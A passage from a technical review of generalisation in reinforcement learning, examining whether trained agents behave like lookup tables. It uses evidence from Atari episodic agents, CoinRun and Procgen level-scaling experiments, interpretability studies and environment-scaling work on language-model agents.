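Chollet's main example of skill without generality is OpenAI Five, a system trained to play the team game Dota 2. According to Chollet, it trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, non-champion players found strategies within days that beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

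OpenAI Five's defeats are better evidence of brittleness than its restriction to 16 characters. It had trained only on those characters, so its inability to play others shows how narrow its training was, not how badly its skills transferred. The defeats suggest that it coped poorly with strategies it had rarely met, but they don't explain why. Its opponents may have led it into situations unlike any it had stored, or they may have exploited a rule that worked only against its training opponents. Chollet suggests a more informative test, measuring how efficiently such a system learns to play characters it has never used. He writes that a strong human player can do well with a new character at the first attempt.

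### What dense sampling costs

A table needs a stored example close to every situation the agent will meet. If we divide each dimension of the situation into ten cells and require one example per cell, the number of examples is

N = 10^d

where d is the number of dimensions. Two dimensions need 100 examples, and ten need ten billion. Blundell and colleagues' agents acted 15 times per second of play, and at that rate it would take 21 years to collect ten billion examples. Even 45,000 years would cover only 13 dimensions, and only if almost no two examples fell into the same cell.

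Raw images have far more dimensions than that. Andoni and Indyk point out that an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel. If pixels varied independently, no agent could sample their combinations densely. Chollet thinks dense sampling is impractical for valuable real-world tasks such as driving. He cites a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for a network to learn to drive by ordinary supervised learning.

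In a game, however, pixels do not vary independently, because a program draws the screen from far fewer variables. Six numbers describe most of what matters in Pong: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the height of each paddle. Dividing each number's range into ten cells gives a million combinations, and collecting one example of each would take about 19 hours of play at 15 examples a second. In the grid, 75 zeros and ones could form about 4 × 10²² combinations, but only 55,176 can occur in training.

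The Atari console's memory gives a rough upper limit on the number of dimensions along which any of its games varies. Tang and colleagues describe the memory's contents as 128 whole numbers, whereas the reduced screens they gave their agents had 2,704 pixels. The actual number of dimensions is probably well below 128, since many of the numbers in memory are likely to change together or hardly at all.

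An agent also visits only some of the situations that a game allows. Blundell and colleagues found that their agents returned to exactly the same state between 10% and 60% of the time, depending on the Atari game. These games were deterministic and had only 30 possible starting states, which made exact repeats more likely. In three-dimensional mazes with random starting positions, the figure was below 0.1%. A table could therefore often find an exact match in the standard Atari games of the time, but in the mazes it had to rely almost entirely on similar states.

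Dense sampling requires more examples when the hash function distinguishes irrelevant details. If a game has ten background colours and the hash function distinguishes them, the table needs up to ten times as many examples as it would if the function ignored the background.

### Telling a table from a shortcut

A table should fail gradually as situations become less like the ones it has stored, whereas an agent that uses a shortcut should fail abruptly when the feature it relies on changes or no longer predicts reward, even if the scene looks familiar. As long as the feature still predicts reward, the agent should cope with very unfamiliar scenes. In the grid, the edge rule solves every level in which all five walls have moved, while the lookup policy solves only 8% of them.

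Moving the coin does not show whether a policy uses a table or a shortcut, because either kind heads for the coin's old position. A better experiment first changes much of the scene but leaves the suspected feature alone, which should make a table policy perform worse but not a shortcut policy. It then changes only that feature in an otherwise familiar scene, which should immediately make a shortcut policy choose wrong moves. In the Pong test suggested earlier, where only the opponent's paddle changes height, a table policy should still match the screen to a stored one with the ball in the same position and make roughly the right move, unless the opponent's paddle dominates its measure of similarity.

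The explanations also differ on how an agent should respond to new training data. A table improves only near the examples added to it, so training on a level with a moved coin would help only in levels with similar walls and a similar coin position. An agent that relies on a shortcut might instead switch to a different rule and improve everywhere. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents improved quickly once a few training levels had a randomly placed coin. This looks more like a change of rule than a table filling up, although a table with a learned measure of similarity might improve just as quickly.

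These predictions have exceptions. A table can fail abruptly if two nearly identical pictures require different moves, as in the example of the moved coin. A learned hash function may also weight one feature so heavily that a small visible change to it puts the scene far from every stored case, and the table would then fail in the same way as a shortcut.

The shortcut and table explanations can both be true of the same agent, because the first is about which features its behaviour depends on and the second is about how it gets from those features to an action. Chollet's paper contains both ideas, since he also writes that gradient descent is good at exploiting shortcuts such as surface textures.

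In the grid, a lookup policy could store the positions of the agent and the walls but not the coin. Moving the coin would then not change the policy's hash codes, and the agent would go to the coin's old position as reliably as if it followed the edge rule. Its success would still decline step by step as more walls moved. Finding one kind of failure in an agent therefore does not rule out the other.

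## How far trained networks behave like lookup tables

Chollet's comparison could be literally true, if a network's internal activity works as a hash code, or true in a looser sense, if each prediction depends on similar training cases. There is evidence on both, and ordinary deep networks can also be compared directly with agents that do act by lookup.

### On/off patterns as hash codes

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a given input, a unit is either on (positive output) or off (zero output), so the network's pattern of activity can be written as a string of bits, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

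In the first layer, these bits closely resemble Charikar's hash codes. Each bit records which side of a flat boundary an item lies on, but in the network, training sets the boundary's direction and position. Units in later layers apply the same test to the outputs of earlier layers, so their boundaries in the input space can bend.

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, tested how well the bits work as a hash code. They trained several kinds of image classifier and recorded the pattern of on and off units for each image. To find out whether different images get different patterns, they calculated

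redundancy ratio = (n − m) / n

where n is the number of images and m is the number of different patterns. The ratio is 0 if every image has a pattern of its own. For trained networks of ordinary size, it was almost 0.

They also checked whether images of the same kind have similar patterns. They kept only the bits and gave them to simple methods such as k-nearest neighbours, which labels an item by a vote among the most similar stored items. With bits from five convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, k-nearest neighbours was between 98.6% and 99.5% accurate, so the bits alone hold nearly all the information needed to tell the digits apart.

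Other results from the same experiments fit the comparison less well. An untrained network also gave almost every digit image its own pattern, so a low redundancy ratio doesn't show that a network has learned. Training changed which images had similar patterns. A locality-sensitive hash table relies on similar items sharing a bucket, but in these networks almost no two training images shared a pattern. A new image will therefore usually fall into an empty bucket, and a hash table would have nothing to return for it.

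The network still produces an answer because it computes one with a linear formula instead of looking up a stored answer for each pattern. Inputs with the same pattern share a formula but can get different outputs. Take a network with one input x and two ReLU units, max(0, x − 2) and max(0, 5 − x), whose output is three times the first plus the second. The inputs 3 and 4 turn both units on, so they share the code 11, but their outputs are 5 and 7. A table with one answer per code would have to give both inputs the same output.

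The codes also improved as the training set grew. Fewer unseen test images shared a pattern, and simple classifiers became more accurate on the codes. In one set of experiments, the accuracy of k-nearest neighbours rose from 10% to 45%. Adding items to a table with a fixed hash function only fills more buckets, whereas training these networks on more images moved the boundaries between buckets.

### Predictions as sums over training examples

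Domingos (2020) makes a more general argument in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine stores its training examples and predicts by adding up their influence on a new input x:

y(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where K, the kernel, measures the similarity between x and the stored example xᵢ, aᵢ is that example's weight, and b is a starting value.

The result follows from what a single training step does. Gradient descent on example xᵢ shifts the network's weights in proportion to the error on that example. If the loss is the squared error and the step is small, the output for another input x changes by about

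change in y(x) ≈ η × errorᵢ × ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

where η is the step size and ∇y is the direction in weight space that raises the output fastest. The dot product is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives Domingos's formula. K is the dot product accumulated along the path the weights took, aᵢ is an average of the errors on xᵢ, and b is the untrained network's output.

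This form puts no limit on how far a model can generalise. Suppose the model y = w × x starts with w = 0 and takes one step of size 0.1 on the example x = 2 with target 6. The error is 6, so w becomes 1.2. The output is now 3.6 for x = 3 and 360 for x = 300. The stored example changes the output most for inputs far away from it, which is the opposite of local generalisation.

The main objection is that the kernel depends on every weight setting the network passed through during training, whereas the designer of an ordinary kernel machine chooses the measure of similarity in advance. The averages aᵢ also change with x. Nobody can use the formula to predict how a network will treat a new input without training the network first. The formula also applies both to models that memorise and to models that learn a general rule, so it is not evidence for either.

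We can still use the dot product to measure how table-like a network's learning is. In a table, every state has its own entry, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so the dot product for two different states is 0.

### Bootstrapping and weak sharing between states

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) measures this dot product, which it calls function interference. In one experiment, agents explored a hidden picture through a small window and had to say what it showed. For agents trained with a version of DQN on enough pictures, lower interference went with a larger generalisation gap. For ordinary classifiers, it went with a smaller gap. The pattern for the DQN agents was much weaker when the researchers pooled the results across all network and training set sizes.

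The Atari experiments by Bengio and colleagues are more informative because they varied the training targets while keeping the recorded play the same. Networks learned to predict values from an expert agent's games of Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest. Some had fixed targets, such as the returns the expert actually received, while others used Q-learning, with targets that depended on their own estimates. The researchers updated a network on one moment of a game, then checked how its error changed at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later.

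With fixed targets, an update usually improved predictions for moments up to about ten steps before or after. With Q-learning, the improvement was more than ten times smaller and faded faster, and with two of the optimisers the predictions got slightly worse. Relying less on bootstrapping also made the gradients of neighbouring moments more alike in Ms. Pac-Man. How much a network behaves like a lookup table therefore depends partly on how it learns.

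Bengio and colleagues suspect that inconsistent errors are the cause. Suppose there are no rewards or discounting, and the value estimates for successive states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each estimate's target is the next one, so all are too low, and an update that raises several together improves them all. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, they are alternately too low and too high, and the same update makes half of them worse. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN agents with high interference and errors that often changed sign scored much worse than others. Weak sharing between states may therefore protect an agent from its own bad estimates while making it generalise less well.

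They admit they have no full explanation, but conclude that Q-learning produces networks that memorise, "not unlike table lookup". Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, attributes this memorisation to early training, when the prediction targets have little structure. She proposes distillation as a remedy, in which a new network learns to copy the trained agent and so never has to fit those early targets.

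This evidence applies more to DQN and its relatives than to policy-gradient agents, which did not show the same pattern in the hidden-picture task. If weak sharing were the main reason agents fail in altered games, DQN should do worse than PPO in those games. In Pong with a motionless opponent, both fell to −15. This is only one game, but it suggests that something else caused the drop.

### Agents that really are tables

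The episodic agent that Blundell and colleagues built for Atari stores only the highest return that has followed each action in each situation. Its entries never decrease, so a single lucky result can permanently raise a stored value. This does little harm in a deterministic game, but it makes the method unsuitable where outcomes are random.

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, replaced the fixed measure of similarity with a trained one. In their agent, NEC, a convolutional network turns the screen into a key, which is a short list of numbers. The agent finds the 50 nearest stored keys for each action and averages their values, giving each a weight proportional to

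1 / (squared distance + 0.001)

If two stored keys have squared distances of 0.009 and 0.099, the first gets ten times the weight of the second. If their stored values are 5 and 16, the estimate is 6. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, then adds the new situation to the table. Gradient descent slowly adjusts the network so that the keys give better estimates.

Pritzel and colleagues compared both agents with DQN and with prioritised replay, a version of DQN that revisits informative experiences more often. The scores below are medians over 57 Atari games, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

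| Frames | Hours of play | Blundell's agent | NEC | DQN | Prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 12.8 | 16.7 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| 4 million | 19 | 26.6 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 million | 46 | 45.4 | 54.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| 20 million | 93 | 55.9 | 72.0 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| 40 million | 185 | 61.9 | 83.3 | 52.7 | 89.0 |

The two table-based agents, NEC and Blundell's, were far ahead early on, but prioritised replay had overtaken both by 40 million frames. DQN had also narrowly passed them on mean score, which a few very high results can dominate. The means were 332 for prioritised replay, 151 for DQN, 145 for NEC and 142 for Blundell's agent.

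NEC's early lead has other causes besides lookup. Its stored values include the rewards from the next 100 steps, whereas DQN passes reward back one step at a time. DQN also trains on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, which removes the difference between large and small rewards. Pritzel and colleagues note that clipping matters in Ms. Pac-Man, where NEC hunted the enemies for large rewards while the other agents collected pellets. Clipping makes no difference in Pong, where NEC still learned much faster but did not reach a higher final score.

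Tables also did well where exact repeats were rare. In a three-dimensional maze game with apples to collect and lemons to avoid, Blundell and colleagues' agent needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a level that took A3C, a policy-gradient agent, over 40 million steps. In a simpler game with only apples, A3C eventually found a more efficient strategy and outperformed their agent.

### Whether a table is enough

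Tables reached respectable scores in many games, which supports part of Chollet's claim that a table can solve a game if it has enough data. It is still unknown whether tables would match the best networks with unlimited data, because the tables tested could hold only a limited number of entries. NEC keeps at most 500,000 entries per action, or 3 million in a game with six actions. Forty million frames contain 10 million decisions, so the agent may have to discard much of its experience.

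Shen and Yang (2021), in *Theoretically Principled Deep RL Acceleration via Nearest Neighbor Function Approximation*, prove a version of the claim for deterministic environments. Over K episodes, the total reward that their nearest-neighbour learner loses compared with the best policy grows no faster than

H × (D × L × K)^(d/(d+1))

where H is the length of an episode, D is the largest distance between two situations, L is how sharply values can change with distance, and d is the number of dimensions along which situations really vary. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. To halve this bound, the learner needs 2^(d+1) times as many episodes, which is 64 times as many for five dimensions and 2,048 for ten.

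The proof assumes that similar situations have similar values. If values change twice as sharply with distance, keeping the same bound takes 2^d times as many episodes. The moved coin in the five-by-five grid causes the same difficulty. Enough data overcomes it, but the amount needed depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

A model with the right structure can need far fewer examples than a lookup table. *ResMem* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simple prediction problem in which the true rule is linear. Its error bound for a pure nearest-neighbour table shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. For the part of the rule that a linear network can learn, the bound shrinks like n^(−2/3) in any number of dimensions. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many examples for the network, but ten billion times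 as many for a table in ten dimensions.

### When training sets the measure of similarity

A learned measure of similarity can ignore differences that don't matter. Suppose the key in the grid consists only of the coin's position relative to the agent and which of the four neighbouring squares are blocked. There are at most 80 × 16 = 1,280 such keys, compared with 55,176 pictures, and they cover every position of the coin. But the agent can no longer detect a dead end two squares away.

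NEC learns its key, while Blundell's agent compares screens using a fixed measure. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, NEC averaged 20.4 and Blundell's agent averaged −20.0 in Pritzel and colleagues' game-by-game results. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a fixed measure barely distinguishes screens with the ball in different places. But Blundell's agent did better in Space Invaders and in Q\*bert, where it scored 12,500 to NEC's 7,419. The agents also differ in other ways, including how they calculate the stored values.

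The comparison shows that a learned key can make better use of experience within a game. Neither paper tested its agents on unseen levels, so it is unclear whether this advantage carries over when the game changes.

### Instructions the agent never practised

The lookup comparison faces a harder test when agents must combine things they learned separately. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional room to follow short written instructions. It learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time.

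In a second experiment, the agent practised lifting every object but placing only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then placed the remaining objects with over 90% accuracy. Hill and colleagues point out that the movements for lifting hardly depend on the object's shape, which makes the task easier than it would be for a real robot.

A table that copies only the most similar case would struggle here. For "put a pencil on the bed", one close match is "lift a pencil", which leaves the pencil in the air. Another is "put a spaceship on the bed", which moves the wrong object. Lookup could still work if the table matched on the pencil until the agent held it, and then on the bed. The result is therefore evidence against lookup with a fixed measure of similarity, but not against lookup with a learned one.

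The agent had more trouble with the word "not". It learned to find every object by name, but practised negated instructions, such as "find not a box", with only some of the names. Each room held two objects, so an agent that guessed would be right half the time.

| Names practised with "not" | Accuracy on practised names | Accuracy on other names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
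| 100 | 91% | 78% |

After practising with six names, the agent went to the forbidden object more often than not. A lookup that matched on the noun would make the same mistake, because the familiar instruction nearest to "not a box" is "find a box". Hill and colleagues suspect instead that the agent took "not a box" to mean one of the other objects it had practised with. Either way, with 100 names the agent learned something that carried over to names outside the practised set.

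The agent's view also affected how well it generalised. In a simplified version of the putting task, agents scored 63% on new combinations in the three-dimensional room but 40% in a flat grid seen from above. Centring the grid on the agent raised this to 60%. A fixed hash function might also benefit from centring, because a given arrangement of nearby objects then looks the same wherever the agent stands.

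Hill and colleagues concede that one can always describe this kind of generalisation as interpolation, but they reply that the test instructions differed in kind from the training ones.

### Whether the comparison still predicts anything

A trained network's reach can grow with more data, contrary to Chollet's premise that a system's reach stays fixed. In a study by He and colleagues, codes for unseen images improved with more training images, and Hill and colleagues' agent handled "not" better after practising it with more names. The premise that a table suffices given dense enough data is correct if similar situations have similar values.

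It is harder to judge the premise that networks handle only situations similar to those they have stored. If the measure of similarity is itself learned in training, almost any result can be made to fit the premise. An agent's success in a strange-looking level can be explained by saying that the level was similar to stored ones by the network's measure, and its failure by saying that the level was not.

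To make a real prediction, researchers have to measure similarity inside the network before they test the agent. Witty and colleagues came close to this in Amidar, where the agent did worst in states whose last-layer activations were furthest from any in training. A stricter test would also predict the agent's action. For each altered level, researchers would find the training situation with the closest activations and check whether the agent repeats the action it took there. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that nearest-neighbour lookup on a network's learned features classifies about as accurately as the network itself, but two methods with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Comparing mistakes is the better test, because lookup and a general rule often agree when the agent is right.

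The CoinRun agents would be good subjects for testing whether trained networks look up actions by overall similarity. If an agent runs past the coin because its internal representation omits the coin, moving the coin should barely change its last-layer activations. If the activations change a great deal and the agent still runs to the end of the level, lookup by overall similarity is a poor explanation of its behaviour.

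## How variation in the training environments changes what is learned

An agent that memorises its training levels must store more with each level added, while a general rule stays the same size. Training on enough levels should therefore push the agent towards the general rule. The number needed depends on the game and the network, and adding levels does not correct a rule that relies on a feature they all share.

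### How many levels CoinRun takes

CoinRun suits this question because its level generator accepts about four billion seeds. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. They trained each agent for 256 million steps and repeated the experiment five times with fresh levels. An agent with the unlimited supply played about two million levels. If the others played as many episodes, they played each level about 20,000 times with a set of 100 and about 125 times with a set of 16,000.

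The researchers compared the small NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA, the same two networks that Song and colleagues trained on Sonic. The scores are roughly the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
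| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, NatureCNN and IMPALA did equally badly on new levels, so using a better network did not help when levels were scarce. With 4,000, their scores on new levels were more than 17 points apart. Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels, but NatureCNN still had a gap between training and new levels of 12 points at 4,000 and nearly 2 at 16,000. IMPALA's gap at 16,000 was 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

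NatureCNN's training score fell by about ten points as the number of levels grew, while its score on new levels kept rising. A network that was running out of capacity to memorise levels would show this pattern. The table shows no sharp threshold at which either network switches from memorising to learning a general skill.

In two other games, agents needed different numbers of training levels to score about as well on new levels as on the training ones. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it and has to remember where it has been. The gap between the two scores was 24 points with 1,000 mazes, 12 with 16,000 and about 1 with 64,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent has to collect several coins scattered over a larger level. Its training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then climbed to 15.2 with 409,600, while its score on new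 levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2.

The rise in the training score as levels are added is surprising, because a bigger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum. With many levels, an agent is more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to the next, and those skills then earn a higher score than memorising does, even on the training levels.

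### Procgen and the random baseline

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) ran the same kind of experiment on all 16 Procgen games, which include a version of CoinRun. Agents trained for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels. In almost every game, they overfitted badly to small sets of levels, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the training score again rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough.

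Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues also imitated the Atari benchmark by having agents play a fixed sequence of levels. An agent began each episode on the first level, moved to the next when it completed one, and returned to the first when it failed. It rarely got past the twentieth level. Most agents became competent on the first several levels, which looked like progress, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied there.

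Some agents do better than random play on their training levels but not on new ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of several Procgen games and compared them with random play on the same levels. Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise. The agents trained longest on it averaged 6.94 on their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels they averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play.

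Keshari's agents were weak, averaging only 0.19 on new levels after 8 million steps, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best attainable score. But weak training alone probably doesn't explain the Heist result, because Keshari reads a similar score on new levels from the curves that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues published for their own agents. More training on the same 200 levels also did not raise the score on new levels, which stayed near 3 between 8 million and 25 million steps while the score on the training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training time was not the only difference.

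### When new levels are scarce

Researchers who cannot add levels can try to get more out of the ones they have. Cobbe and colleagues tested the standard remedies on IMPALA agents with 500 CoinRun levels:

- Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, reduced the gap a little. A probability of 10% worked best, and training took longer.
- Weight decay reduced it more.
- Masking random rectangles of the screen with random colours raised the score on new levels.
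- Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity using averages over the current batch of data, also raised it.

Combining the last three gave only slightly better results than the best of them alone, so they may all address the same weakness.

Randomness helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones or increased the bonus PPO gives for keeping the policy's choices spread out. Random actions can take the agent to parts of a level it would otherwise not see, much as they widened the experience of Suau and colleagues' agents. Sticky actions repeat the previous action, which usually leaves the agent near its usual route. This may explain why they did little to stop agents memorising mazes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit of randomness to differ considerably between games.

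Larger networks helped as well. A version of IMPALA with more layers and twice as many channels did better than the original in CoinRun, although even larger networks brought diminishing returns. In Procgen, widening IMPALA by factors of two and four improved scores on both training and new levels, while NatureCNN almost completely failed to learn. These results count against the intuition that a bigger network overfits more because it has more room to memorise.

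### What changes inside the network

Test scores can't show what an agent has learned to detect. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) looked inside a CoinRun network that had trained for about two billion steps. They grouped the activity of a middle layer into a few features, then traced how much each feature raised or lowered the network's estimate of success. Several features corresponded to objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

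To check that the agent used these features, the researchers edited the network's weights to suppress the buzzsaw feature. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes barely changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.2%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Still, the edit is stronger evidence than a saliency map, because it changed the agent's behaviour as the researchers predicted.

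They then varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers judged whether each network's features were interpretable, meaning that a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the value estimate sensibly. Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels. The figures below are averages over both networks and, for the features, both judges.

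| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on 100 levels relied on irrelevant background objects. Its value estimate rose smoothly as the level went on, as if it had memorised the number of steps left. Raileanu and Fergus found the same smooth rise in an agent trained on 200 levels of Ninja.

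Hilton and colleagues propose the "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to appear if and only if the training levels are diverse enough. They reason that a feature usually makes sense to a person only if it is general, and that training does not push a network to learn general features when it can memorise instead.

The table fits the hypothesis, but the judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The judges did not know the number of levels but could sometimes guess it from the smoothness of the value estimates. They also stopped judging once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

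An agent with recognisable features can also have learned the wrong goal. The coin was at the far end of all these levels, so a network could detect buzzsaws and enemies perfectly and still have learned only to run to the right.

### Which features have to vary

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in the layer that picks out objects, and CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects. It draws the pictures of those objects from a small fixed set, and the early layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours. The researchers tried to change this by generating new pictures for the objects, but their images of what the network responded to became no clearer. They suspect that small clusters of pixels were still enough to tell the objects apart. If a simple rule like this still works, varying the pictures does little to change what the network learns.

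The same is true of goals. In the five-by-five grid, two training levels with the coin in different places would be stronger evidence against the edge rule than all 14,520 levels with the coin in one place. Similarly, a few randomly placed coins changed what the CoinRun agents learned.

An agent generally copes with new values of a feature only if that feature varied in training, but there are exceptions in both directions. Hill and colleagues' agent lifted objects that it had only practised finding, and the maze agents kept using location as a guide even when the cheese's position varied in training.

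Robot-control tasks with altered images give a more recent example. *VIGOR* (2026) compares several methods for helping agents cope with visual distractions absent from their training. It covers seven types of distraction, each in an easy and a hard version. On the hard version with moving video backgrounds, SimGRL had the best score, about 0.79, and its training includes the same kind of change, with many altered backgrounds.

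Robotics researchers use variation to prepare an agent for conditions they cannot reproduce exactly. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) defines domain randomisation as choosing a simulator's settings at random during training. Typical settings are friction and surface texture. In 2019 OpenAI used the method to train a controller for a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube in simulation, varying properties such as the size of the cube. It then ran the controller on a real hand, so the held-out environment was the physical world, which no seed of the simulator reproduces. The real hand could solve the cube, though not reliably.

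XLand, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind introduced in 2021, varies the goal and the other players as well as the terrain. It builds goals by combining simple conditions, such as seeing an opponent or staying out of an opponent's sight. Agents trained in XLand could play many games they had never trained on, and with a little extra training they learned some games that agents trained from scratch could not.

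The XLand agents sometimes used ramps to climb but often failed to use them to cross gaps, and they did badly in unfamiliar cooperative games that required following another player. The held-out games used the same kinds of objects and conditions as the training games. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can generalise to new combinations of familiar parts, but they provide little evidence about parts the generator never produces.

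### New levels or new environments

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways of adding training data: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with different rules. By this standard, a new CoinRun level is hardly a new environment, because it has the same rules as the levels the agent has already trained on.

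Most of the recent evidence on adding environments comes from agents built on language models. These agents start with a lot of knowledge, so the results may not carry over to networks that start from random weights. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the numbers of environments, tasks and attempts separately. When the researchers varied environments or tasks, they kept training at 256,000 task-environment pairings so that agents with more environments did not also get more practice. Scores improved fastest with more environments and slowest with more attempts. Adding tasks made almost no difference when there were few environments.

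Other studies agree that repeated data is a poor substitute for new environments. *RLVE* (2025) tested language models on 50 held-out environments and found that they consistently did better after training in more environments. One environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems cannot explain the gain. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives a similar result for navigation. More data from the same locations had a negligible effect, while data from additional locations reduced failures according to a power law:

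failure rate = β × (number of locations)^α

where α is negative. If α were −0.5, for example, four times as many locations would halve the failure rate.

Adding training environments usually improves performance less as their number grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score of agents that use software tools rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with nearly 2,000. Much of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments.

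Adding environments can also lower performance. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes agents that work with images as well as text. In one experiment, each environment supplied 256 training examples, so adding environments did not reduce training on the others. The success rate in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. The success rate in familiar environments also fell, from a peak of 66.3% with 40 training environments to 42.1% with 160.

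Since scores fell on both, the agents trained on the larger set learned less overall, rather than just learning a narrower policy. Jiang and colleagues give three requirements for a useful training environment that suggest possible reasons. The agent must have room to improve in it and be able to learn from it efficiently, and the right behaviour there must not conflict with the right behaviour elsewhere. A large, unselected collection may include many environments that fail one of these requirements.

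### The objection that the generator is known

By Chollet's standard, unseen levels from a known generator test only local generalisation, however many levels the agent trained on.

Even a sparse sample of levels can be a dense sample of screens. The 16,000 CoinRun training levels are about one in 268,000 of those the seeds can produce, yet IMPALA agents completed almost 98% of new ones. The agent sees only the part of the level around it, and the generator builds every level from a small stock of walls, boxes and hazards, so during training an agent may see close matches for most single screens thousands of times. A better test of generalisation would withhold a combination, such as a buzzsaw next to a moving enemy, from every training level and then test the agent on it.

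Jiang and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Chollet's through a different argument. A simulator with adjustable settings offers only experiences within the domain its designers chose, even if it covers an enormous range of tasks. Exploring the simulator more thoroughly changes how often and in what order the agent has those experiences, but it can't add experiences from outside that domain. Their example is a virtual assistant that trains on simulated web pages and then has to use real ones with designs the simulator lacks.

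They propose extending the generator throughout training, guided by the agent's weaknesses. People could add missing features to the simulator, or the agent could collect new data while in use. If it collects data without guidance, it may narrow its own experience, as agents did in the icy maze. For example, a shopping assistant that finds good deals on one site may visit it more and more, and so never learn to use the others.

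The robot hand is a partial answer to Chollet, because its controller worked outside the simulator. But its designers knew what a real hand and cube were like, so they could choose variation that would prepare the controller for them. Chollet's broad generalisation requires coping with situations the designers did not foresee, and successful transfer to a target they had planned for does not demonstrate that.

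### When the agent cannot know which rule is right

An agent trained on a limited set of levels is also left uncertain about how the rest of the game works. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that this uncertainty changes which policy is best. In their main example, an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. It loses a point for each wrong answer and guesses again from the same picture. The episode ends when it answers correctly.

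The agent can learn the answer for every training picture, so the best policy on those pictures is to name the item at once. Suppose an episode ends after 20 guesses and the agent sees a new picture. Based on its training, the picture has a 64% chance of being a t-shirt and a 36% chance of being a coat.

| Policy for the new picture | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Always guess "t-shirt" | 7.20 |
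| Guess at random, "t-shirt" 57% of the time | 0.96 |
| Guess "t-shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong | 0.36 |

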